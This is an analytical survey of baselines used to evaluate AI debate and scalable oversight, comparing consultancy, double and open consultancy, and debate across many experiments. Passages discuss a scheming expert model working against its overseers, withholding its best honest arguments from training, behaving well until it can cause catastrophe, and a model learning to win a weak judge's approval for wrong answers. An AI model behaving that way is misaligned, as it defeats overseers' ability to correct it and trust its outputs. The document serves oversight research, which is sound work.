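Burleigh thought the baseline's prompt was poor. It required scores from 1 to 20 on six criteria, one of which was how well an answer addressed its opponent's points, although neither answer had been written as part of a debate. The model had to add up its own scores, which invites arithmetic mistakes, and explain them only afterwards. Burleigh's stronger version marked where each answer began and ended, dropped the irrelevant criterion, required a short analysis before each score, and used software to add up the scores. It also repeated the scoring for as many rounds as SAMRE had used.

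GPT-4o mini then judged 300 pairs of answers that people had already compared. Burleigh measured agreement with the human choices by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance:

- weak baseline: 0.321
- SAMRE: 0.369
- strong baseline: 0.411

SAMRE beat the baseline published in the paper but lost to the stronger one. It also needed four model calls per round (two for the advocates, one for feedback and one for scores), while the strong baseline needed one. Burleigh set the model's randomness to zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the extra rounds probably did little for the strong baseline, and most of its improvement probably came from the prompt.

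The re-test has its own weaknesses. In Burleigh's published code, the weak baseline's prompt contains the word "question" where the actual question should be, so that judge compared two answers without seeing the question. This may have inflated SAMRE's lead over the weak baseline. SAMRE's deficit of 0.042 against the strong baseline could also be due to chance, since the re-test used 300 pairs.

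More importantly, SAMRE kept the faults that Burleigh had removed from the baseline, including the 20-point scale, the irrelevant criterion and the adding up of scores. Because the original comparison gave SAMRE better conditions and the re-test gave the baseline a better prompt, neither shows what advocates add to a well-prompted judge. A fourth condition, SAMRE with the improved scoring prompt, would have shown that.

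Sometimes a better prompt makes a long protocol unnecessary. Bertalanič and Fortuna told a single Qwen agent to work carefully and check its answer, and gave it ten times as much space to respond. It answered 66.7% of the MMLU questions correctly with an average of 619 tokens, while the ten-agent debate answered 60.7% correctly with an average of 17,401. But the same instruction lowered Ministral's score on GSM-Hard from 24.7% to 18.7%.

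### Equal disturbance

Some experiments on models change one detail of a prompt and count how often the answer changes. Researchers use them to look for bias, and many sycophancy tests work the same way, by adding a user's opinion to a question. The baseline is usually the original prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too weak, because changing the detail also changes the wording, and models often react to harmless rewording.

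One experiment used 919 medical exam questions that describe a patient. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them when the patient's gender was swapped, and to 14.1% when the gender stayed the same but one sentence was reworded without changing its meaning. The 0.8-point difference could be chance, so the 14.9% rate alone is not strong evidence that gender affects the model's diagnoses.

A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it changes the text about as much as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. Their main baseline therefore uses paraphrases that alter roughly the same share of tokens as the targeted edit.

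A new analysis applied this adjusted baseline to MedPerturb, a study which had reported that models react to patients' gender and writing style. The analysis ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three medical decisions, five measures of change and two Llama models. Five remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added colourful language, such as exclamations and words like "really", and none involved gender.

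Asking the model the same question again, as some of the sycophancy tests described earlier do, was too weak a baseline here. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 changed answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 did not change them more than the paraphrase did. Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary when its input stays the same, but not how much they change in response to new wording.

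A baseline this demanding could hide real effects, so the researchers checked that their comparison could still detect them. They asked the models whether the patient was male, and swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, far more than paraphrasing did. They also tested Qwen3 models on short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography to describe a woman shifted the larger model slightly towards "nurse". The effect was clear, though it rarely changed the final choice.

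Failing to beat the paraphrase baseline doesn't prove that gender has no effect. The MedPerturb analysis used only 100 cases, and paraphrasing a medical case may slightly change its meaning, which would make the baseline harder to beat than it should be. So these tests can't distinguish the effect of gender from that of rewording.

Sycophancy tests could use the same kind of baseline by replacing the user's opinion with a neutral remark of the same length and subtracting the changes the remark causes. The unrelated reasoning in the Ministral experiment was a similar control.

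### When debate does help

Debate can help more when the agents know different things. Chen and colleagues used models from different companies to look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers, and one model often caught an error that another missed. A pair that always settled on the right verdict when either model had it would make 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than its better member.

Chen and colleagues designed a collaborative debate to get some of that benefit. Each debater adds evidence that the other has missed, acknowledges the other's good points, and looks for weaknesses in its own argument. Software checks that quotations match the source. The debaters don't have to agree, because a model reads the discussion in a third call and gives the verdict. If their first answers agree, there is no debate.

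The main score, F2, runs from 0 to 100 and counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.3. Together they scored 83.5 in the collaborative debate, 82.1 when they sought consensus, and 62.1 when each argued for an assigned side. The collaborative debate also beat majority votes that used the same number of tokens. A vote that pooled 28 answers from both models levelled off at about 82.

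The advantage over a strong baseline is real but small, and it depends on the measure. On F1, which gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, collaborative and consensus-seeking debate both scored about 76 in a single run, while the better model alone scored about 75. The choice of partner also matters. Paired with Mistral Small, a much weaker model on this task, GPT-4o mini scored 79.4, slightly less than alone, while Llama improved to 79.8.

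Collaborative debate brought no gain on school maths, where the models were already right about 90% of the time. On the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition with 30 problems, debate scored 20% with 16 calls, compared with 13% for the better model's vote. The difference is two problems.

Mixing models isn't enough by itself to make debate better than voting. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, and a second set of questions gave nearly the same gap. Their agents exchanged answers without the instructions to collaborate or the final judge that Chen and colleagues used, and they answered quiz questions instead of searching for errors. Any of these differences could explain why one study found a benefit and the other did not.

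Debate beat voting in only a few cases. Teams of three strong models scored 0.4 points higher with debate. Teams of five agents drawn from four models, with the weakest model used twice, gained 2.8 points on academic questions. This second result was the only significant win for debate among 20 comparisons by type of team and test, so it may be luck.

Giving copies of one model different personalities doesn't seem to be a good substitute for using different models. Ferreira and colleagues assigned characters such as a pirate captain or a Zen master, and accuracy usually fell. It fell most with three nearly identical characters, by 7.3 points on commonsense questions compared with plain debate. More varied characters reduced accuracy less but still didn't help. The largest model in the study did better with characters than with voting on two tests, by 2 and 4 questions out of 100, but these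 differences are too small to show that large models respond differently.

The evidence favours debate when the models are different but similarly strong, when they often disagree for informative reasons, and when the instructions reward new evidence more than agreement or victory. There also has to be room for improvement. Huang and colleagues add that models correct themselves much more reliably when they get outside feedback, such as the result of running their code. A protocol that uses such feedback should be compared with a baseline that also gets it. Otherwise, the benefit of running the code will look like a benefit of the debate.

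## The argument over one-sided advice as the baseline for AI debate

Multi-agent debate is a way to get better answers out of a group of models. Judged debate is meant to help with *scalable oversight*, the problem of how someone can supervise a model that knows more than they do. If the people whose ratings train a model can't recognise a wrong answer, the training rewards answers that only sound right.

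In judged debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or model, decides which is right. Each debater can expose the other's mistakes, so the honest debater should win if lying is harder than refuting a lie. To test whether debate helps the judge, several early studies compared it with a single adviser who argues for one answer, but critics think this baseline is too easy to beat.

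### Four baselines

The table lists the main baselines for questions with two possible answers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What debate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and both answers | Arguments from a stronger model |
| Consultancy | One adviser's case for an answer assigned at random | The case for the other answer, and rebuttals |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, whose writers never see each other's work | Rebuttals |
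| Open consultancy | One adviser's case for the answer it chose | An opponent |

Whether a judge does better alone or with one-sided advice can depend on the task. A judge who hasn't read the story a question is about can only guess when alone, but a judge who can do the arithmetic in a maths problem may do better without a misleading adviser.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. A consultant who had the story argued for a randomly assigned answer and could reveal short verified quotations. The judge could question the consultant and decide when to stop. The researchers doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy could contain as much text as a round of debate with two speakers, but the judge still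 heard only one side.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback. A model trained that way may learn to argue convincingly for falsehoods, so they induced this behaviour by telling the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. They acknowledged that a real model may be right more than half the time.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added double consultancy, in which the judge always sees a case for the right answer. Debate differs from it mainly in that the debaters can reply to each other, so comparing the two measures what rebuttals contribute, much as the comparison with isolated self-correction did for multi-agent debate. The measure is imperfect because the researchers trained their debaters to win debates and their consultants to persuade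 without an opponent.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but said that consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues more bluntly that the result amounts to saying that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

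Some arithmetic shows how much the random assignment matters. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the judge agrees with a consultant who is right, and *b* the share in which the judge agrees with one who is wrong. The judge's accuracy in consultancy is:

½ × *a* + ½ × (1 − *b*)

Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before they trained it as a judge, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. If a judge agreed that often with both right and wrong consultants, its accuracy would be ½ × 72% + ½ × 28% = 50%, no better than guessing.

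If the consultant instead chooses its own answer, it might choose correctly 88% of the time. A judge who agrees with it in 72% of cases, whether or not it is correct, would then be right in 0.88 × 72 + 0.12 × 28, or about 67%, of cases. A judge who always agreed would score 88%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 67% to 88%, though the judge is no better at telling a good argument from a bad one. Critics of consultancy can point out that its low score results from assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Its defenders can reply that the higher scores come from the model's knowledge and don't measure the supervision.

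The choice of baseline also matters outside the laboratory. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Unlike the consultant, though, an ordinary chat model is not assigned a wrong answer half the time. A default chat model that picks an answer and defends it is closer to open consultancy, except that it may also pick the answer the user seems to want.

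### The case for open consultancy

The best-known argument for a stronger baseline comes from Fabien Roger (2024), in the blog post *Open consultancy*. Roger wanted a way to use an expert model that might be *scheming*, meaning that it might deliberately work against its overseers. Open consultancy, as Roger defines it, is a way of training such a model:

1. The expert picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
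3. A non-expert judge reads both and says how likely the answer is to be correct, and the expert receives this probability as its reward.

After training, the expert's choice becomes the final answer, and the judge no longer decides anything.

Letting an expert model choose which answer to argue for can improve accuracy, even if the model is untrustworthy. Suppose its best case for the true answer would leave the judge 80% sure of that answer, while its best case for the false answer would leave the judge 60% sure of the false one. In consultancy, where the model is assigned a side at random, the judge accepts either case, so accuracy is 50%. In open consultancy, where the model chooses its side, it receives a reward of 0.8 for arguing for the truth and 0.6 for lying, so training pushes even a scheming model towards the truth. If it learns this perfectly, it always gives the right answer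 to questions like this one.

The argument depends on the true side being easier to argue. If the two figures were reversed, open consultancy would be wrong every time, while consultancy would still be right half the time. If they were equal, a scheming expert could choose the wrong answer and be just as persuasive. Roger responds that anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

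The judge also has to keep scoring each justification as if the side had been chosen at random. A judge who noticed that the expert was usually right might give it full marks every time, and the expert could then learn nothing more from the scores.

Roger goes further and argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. In one of the post's toy models, judges' reactions are noisy. On a scale of convincingness, true cases average 0.1 and false cases average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A debate compares one case of each kind, and the true one comes out ahead only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, an expert who knows the averages but can't predict the noise does best by always arguing for the truth. The expert's choice is the final answer and the noise affects only the expert's rewards during training, so open consultancy is right 100% of the time.

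Roger calls this model's assumptions somewhat unrealistic. It assumes that the noise in the two cases is independent, that the expert can't predict it, and that putting the cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Debate could also get much of the same benefit if researchers trained an expert to predict the winner and used that prediction as the answer, which Roger calls distilled debate.

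The post also argues that an expert who is free to choose which answer to defend can work through the problem before committing to one. A debater assigned one answer to a long calculation has little reason to do the calculation honestly, because half the time the result will contradict the answer it has to defend.

For experts trained by reinforcement learning, Roger predicted a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both consultancy and debate on QuALITY, the collection of reading questions that Michael and colleagues had used. He predicted a 50% chance of the same result on GPQA's science questions, for the version in which the expert reasons before choosing a side.

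Later studies have used the name more loosely. Kenton and colleagues did not train their consultants to convince the judge, and neither did Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*. Recchia and colleagues agree with Roger that such training would make the baseline harder to beat, but report that even without it the baseline is difficult to beat reliably. Neither study tests Roger's predictions.

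### Why the split was 50/50

Julian Michael, first author on the paper that introduced consultancy, replied in the comments on *Open consultancy* that the 50/50 split was meant to measure how much useful information each method gives a supervisor, not to be a practical way to get answers. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. When both methods start from 50%, any accuracy above that has to come from what the judge learns.

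The even split also provides many of the cases that matter most for safety, those in which the consultant argues for a wrong answer. About 100 of 200 consultancies are of this kind, compared with only about 20 if the consultant were right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues accept this advantage but point out that people who believe a model is usually right may trust it too much, and that an experiment in which deference leads to 50% accuracy can't directly measure that bias.

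Michael's other objection was that Roger had let only the consultant choose which answer to defend. A model trained for debate could also reason first, choose the answer it expected to win with, and defend it against the most promising alternative. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with *open debate*, in which a debater picks its own answer.

Roger accepted much of this and distinguished two purposes for a baseline. Ordinary consultancy, which Roger called a "debugging baseline", can help researchers learn how to make debate work, but researchers asking how to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative. The same distinction applies in trials with people, where testing a protocol's structure calls for a different control than choosing between tools.

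Some researchers have since adopted both suggestions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one model propose and defend its own answer, while a critic was free to agree or disagree. Their main baseline was open consultancy, which used the same kind of proposer but no critic. They chose it because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes the baseline artificially weak.

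### How convincing an argument is depends on the setting

Another commenter, Akbir Khan (first author of a 2024 study of judged debate), objected to the idea that an argument is equally convincing in every protocol. In a debate, the judge's probabilities for the two answers must add up to 1. In consultancy, the judge hears one case at a time and might find the case for each answer 80% convincing. The truth would then have no advantage, and Roger's condition would fail.

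Khan's example was the square root of 3, which is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it exactly. A persuasive model can make a plausible case either way. A consultant could claim that the root is exactly 97/56 and invite the judge to check. The square of 97/56 is about 3.0003, and a judge with little mathematics might blame rounding for the difference. In a debate, the opponent need only point out that 97² is 9,409 while 3 × 56² is 9,408, which makes the false argument much less convincing.

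Khan thought this would matter most when the expert knows far more than the judge, which is the usual concern in scalable oversight. Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for *AI control*, the study of how to use models safely even if they are scheming.

In reply, Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very capable models, largely because how arguments interact often matters. Roger also conceded that the post might have overstated open consultancy's advantage over ordinary consultancy, but said that only experiments could show when and on which tasks these problems arise. A recent result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) favours Khan. A model trained on maths problems, with a weaker judge's approval as its only reward, first gave more right answers and then learned to win approval for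 wrong ones.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. Debate studies usually report the judge's accuracy, which leads to what Sudhir and colleagues call the "weak baseline problem". A judge alone has less information than one who hears from a stronger model, so almost any help can look like a success. There is no obvious way to correct for this difference. Random consultancy was supposed to solve the problem but is also a weak baseline, for the reasons above.

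A stronger baseline has its own problem. In a protocol called OpenTrust, the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. With a model like that and a weak judge, OpenTrust would beat any real oversight method on accuracy, although it provides no oversight.

They propose asking instead how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Researchers run each question twice, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one, and record how strongly the judge believes the model each time. The *agent score difference* is:

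log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the judge's belief in the true answer after the model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the judge's belief in the false answer after the model argues for that. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, as in the example of Roger's argument, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. A positive score means that the model is more convincing when it argues for the true answer, which is Roger's condition.

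OpenTrust scores zero on this measure, because the judge is certain of whatever the model says and log 1 − log 1 = 0. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater we score. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the difference between their logs is about 1.39. For this kind of debate, the new measure carries the same information as the judge's score.

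In a small experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues applied the idea to 100 school maths problems, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. GPT-4o mini judged arguments by versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some of which had a calculator. To avoid infinite values, the researchers replaced the logarithms with a formula that simplifies to 2 × [*p*(true) − *p*(false)], so scores could range from −2 to 2.

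| Protocol | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A single argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The judge-alone score measures how much the judge favors the true answer before hearing any arguments. Consultancy removed most of that preference, so debate leads consultancy by at least 1.0 but leads the judge alone by less than 0.2.

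Of these protocols, the single argument is closest to the reward in open consultancy. Honesty was rewarded there on average, as it must be for Roger's argument to hold, but no more than it would have been if the judge had read nothing. The problems were also easy, and nobody had trained the models to persuade this judge.

The researchers attribute consultancy's poor result to the judge's questions, which gave the consultant more chances to mislead. The prompts may also have contributed. Consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince. The models that wrote single arguments were given the debaters' prompt, which told them to look for a plausible interpretation of the question that would make their answer right. Testing consultancy with the debaters' prompt would help separate the two explanations.

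### Today's truthful models

Open consultancy is a strong baseline partly because current models usually choose the right answer. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant model's own answer was right for 88% of reading questions, 84% of text questions without a source article and 71% of questions with images. The researchers reused the ordinary consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, so the model didn't choose a side in the consultancies themselves.

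A future model might know the right answer and still argue for the wrong one. If the adviser deliberately chose the wrong answer every time, the judge who agrees with 72% of advisers, right or wrong, would fall from 67% accuracy to 28%. A judge who always agreed would fall from 88% to zero. In ordinary consultancy, both judges would stay at 50%, because the adviser's side is assigned at random. This is a good reason to keep reporting the weaker baseline alongside the stronger one.

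But consultancy tests dishonesty only as well as the model can imitate it. Kenton and colleagues warn that training for honesty may have made their models poor at defending wrong answers. Khan reports trying a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to be helpful, but it had great difficulty following instructions. The agent score difference has the same limitation because it compares honest arguments with dishonest ones that researchers asked for.

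Roger proposes training a model to be convincing, which would be a harder test, but a scheming model could interfere with it. Roger notes that such a model might avoid ever producing its best honest arguments, so training can't reinforce them, or might behave well until a few wrong answers could cause a catastrophe. Both problems also apply to debate.

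## What debate experiments found as the baseline changed

The early experiments that favoured judged debate compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer. Later experiments let the adviser choose its own answer, showed the judge a case for each side, or compared the judge with someone who simply believed the model. Debate's lead has usually shrunk against these stronger baselines but hasn't always disappeared.

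### Human debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, to argue and to judge. Judges who had not read the science fiction stories being discussed were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0.

Consultancy was weak because dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, judges would have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones, because ½ × 88 + ½ × 60 = 74. By that estimate, judges did at least as well with an honest consultant as with a debate.

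The consultants could instead have read the story and chosen their own answer. The researchers estimated that nobody could score above about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. If honest consultants had chosen correctly that often, and judges had responded to right and wrong consultants as before, accuracy would have been 0.925 × 88 + 0.075 × 60, or about 86%, and debate's ten-point lead would have disappeared.

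Debate looks better on a measure that takes confidence into account. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by ignoring the consultant and saying "50%".

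When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Consultancy was therefore a harder baseline to beat when the consultant was worse at deceiving people.

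The comparison between human debate and human consultancy was not fully randomised. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed during those months. The researchers checked their results with partial controls.

### Model debaters and human judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about the same kind of story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had neither the story nor any arguments. That baseline is very weak, since guessing between the two possible answers would score 50% on average. Khan's team also tested consultancy, and judges became less accurate as the consultants became stronger. But Elasky and colleagues point out that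 debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that debate helped partly because debaters quoted evidence the judge couldn't otherwise see.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants chose a statement, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended an assigned statement (consultancy), and then chose again. Of the project's 507 participants across five experiments, only 92 were in this debate condition and 80 in consultancy.

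Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. However, a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't establish that the two changes differ. That requires a direct test of the difference, which the paper reports for model judges but not for human ones.

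The published percentages can be converted back into numbers of people, which makes a rough test possible.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 of 92 | 41 of 80 |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right at the end | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |

The two changes differ by 18.8 points, which splits into the gap at the end and the gap at the start:

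16.3 − (−2.5) = (57.6 − 48.8) + (51.3 − 41.3), or 18.8 = 8.8 + 10.0

More than half of the difference comes from the debate group's lower starting point. Comparing only the final accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.25, while comparing the changes gives about 0.03 or 0.04, before any correction for the paper's many other tests. As a compromise, suppose both groups had started at 50% and then abandoned and corrected answers at the rates in the table. Debate would have finished at about 62% and consultancy at about 49%, a difference of 14 points that is only just significant. Debate probably did better than consultancy here, but the evidence is weaker than the two headline p-values suggest.

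The table also shows that debate's advantage came from people keeping their right answers. People abandoned 44% of their right answers in consultancy, compared with 11% in debate, while wrong answers were corrected about as often in both (41% in consultancy and 35% in debate). Randomly assigning the consultant's side would produce this pattern, because about half the people who started with the right answer would have faced a consultant arguing against it. If Claude had chosen which statement to defend, that would probably have happened to many fewer of them.

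The groups also differed in format and pay. People in the consultancy condition held a live conversation, while people in the debate condition read a finished transcript. Pay averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

An even simpler baseline, asking Claude Sonnet 4 and accepting its answer, would have beaten both conditions. Sonnet 4 is a weaker model than the debaters, but it chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any arguments, compared with 57.6% for the debate group. When Sonnet 4 served as the judge, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies. Debate did help GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%.

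### Both sides, or a free choice of side

Two experiments from 2024 used stronger baselines. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about stories and found that the training made judges more accurate. Their strongest baseline was double consultancy, which gives the judge an independent case for each answer. Consultancy is therefore weaker in large part because the judge sees the case for only one side, and a judge can see both cases without any exchange between debaters.

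The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues added open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chooses, and compared it with open debate, which also includes an opponent. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, open debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Judges did better with an opponent when the model chose the wrong answer, and worse when it chose the right one.

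These two effects can cancel even if the first is much larger. Suppose the model prefers the right answer 88% of the time, and an opponent raises the judge's accuracy by 10 points in the other 12% of cases. That adds 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 points overall. A loss of only 1.4 points in the cases where the model was right would cancel that gain. Adding an opponent may still be worthwhile for someone who mainly fears wrong answers, so studies with this baseline should report the two kinds of case separately.

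When the judge could see all the relevant information, debate also added little to the accuracy the judge achieved alone. It sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker than them.

### A critic against open consultancy

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a weaker model judged whether a proposer's answer was correct, either with a critic (debate) or without one (open consultancy). The proposer and critic were copies of the same stronger model. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid.

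The score was *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines the share of those answers that the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it uses that label. Macro-F1 penalises judges who approve everything. If 75% of answers are correct, such a judge has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 43%. The scores below therefore can't be compared with the accuracies above.

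The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
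| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. In the other two, the results are consistent with no effect, though the experiments could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. This matters most if the verdicts are used as rewards in training.

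Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. First, the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the answer. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

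Second, the judge has to treat the critic's argument as a claim to check. When a critic was present, gpt-oss-20B checked far less often and tended to summarise what the two sides had said. A person who hears two confident experts disagree might do the same.

Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from the data whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairings also involved the most capable models. Because there were only five pairings and the researchers drew their explanation from the same results, the conditions are best treated as a hypothesis for the next experiment. A team can easily check them, though, by measuring its critic and its judge separately on a few hundred answers before it builds a debate.

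Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the proposer's answer and one independent critique, with no rebuttals. The verdicts matched those from full debate 94% to 99% of the time in the successful pairings. On programming with the larger Qwen models, a single critique scored 84.6 and full debate scored 83.3. The exchange of arguments seems to matter much less than the independent critique, at least when models judge finished answers.

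### Strengthening open consultancy

Even open consultancy can be a weaker baseline than it needs to be. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to work through an example itself, and to mark an answer wrong only if it had found an input that made the program fail. Elasky and colleagues replaced these instructions with a simpler prompt. They also tried a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that was arguing. The table gives macro-F1 on the programming problems.

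| Judge and prompt | Open consultancy | Debate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69 | 83 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77 | 85 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80 | 84 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82 | 84 | 2 |

Simplifying the prompt halved debate's lead, almost entirely by raising the baseline's score. The sceptical instructions had led the smaller judge to overrule correct answers when it read only one side's argument. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7 points as the more robust estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the gains of 14 and 15.7 points there may also depend on the wording.

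The stronger judge is as capable as the debaters, so the experiment no longer represents a weak supervisor overseeing a strong model. The result still fits the first condition, because a critic has less to add when the judge is better.

Debate also uses more computation than open consultancy, since two models speak. As a check, Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary version of double consultancy on two of the programming pairings. Two consultants independently wrote and defended their own answers, and the judge ruled on each. With the larger Qwen models, the score rose from 69.5 with one consultant to 71.7 with two, a difference that could be due to chance. With the smaller models, it fell from 69.4 to 63.8 (p = 0.003).

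The paper presents this as evidence that extra computation does not explain debate's gain. That is plausible for the larger pairing, where 71.7 is still well below debate's 83. But both statistical tests compare two consultants with one, not with debate. In the smaller pairing, debate had shown no gain to explain. These two consultants could also both defend the same wrong answer, unlike those in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues.

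### Simply believing the model

Recchia and colleagues asked whether people who try to oversee a model do better than people who just accept its answers. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Unlike consultancy's even split between right and wrong answers, this allows confirmation bias, since people who expect the model to be right may look for reasons to agree with it.

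In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, talked with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them read arguments for both answers before the conversation, much as in double consultancy. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answers were right on exactly three of the four questions each person saw.

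People were right 55% of the time before they talked with the model. Afterwards, those who had seen both arguments were right 73% of the time and those who had not were right 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%, significantly better than the group without the arguments.

The arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model. When its answer was wrong, people who had read both sides were more often right than those who hadn't (p < 0.001), though this analysis was unplanned. The finding resembles the 2024 result for open debate with model judges. But people who had read both sides gave probabilities that were further from the truth on average, because the other group trusted the model more and the model was usually right.

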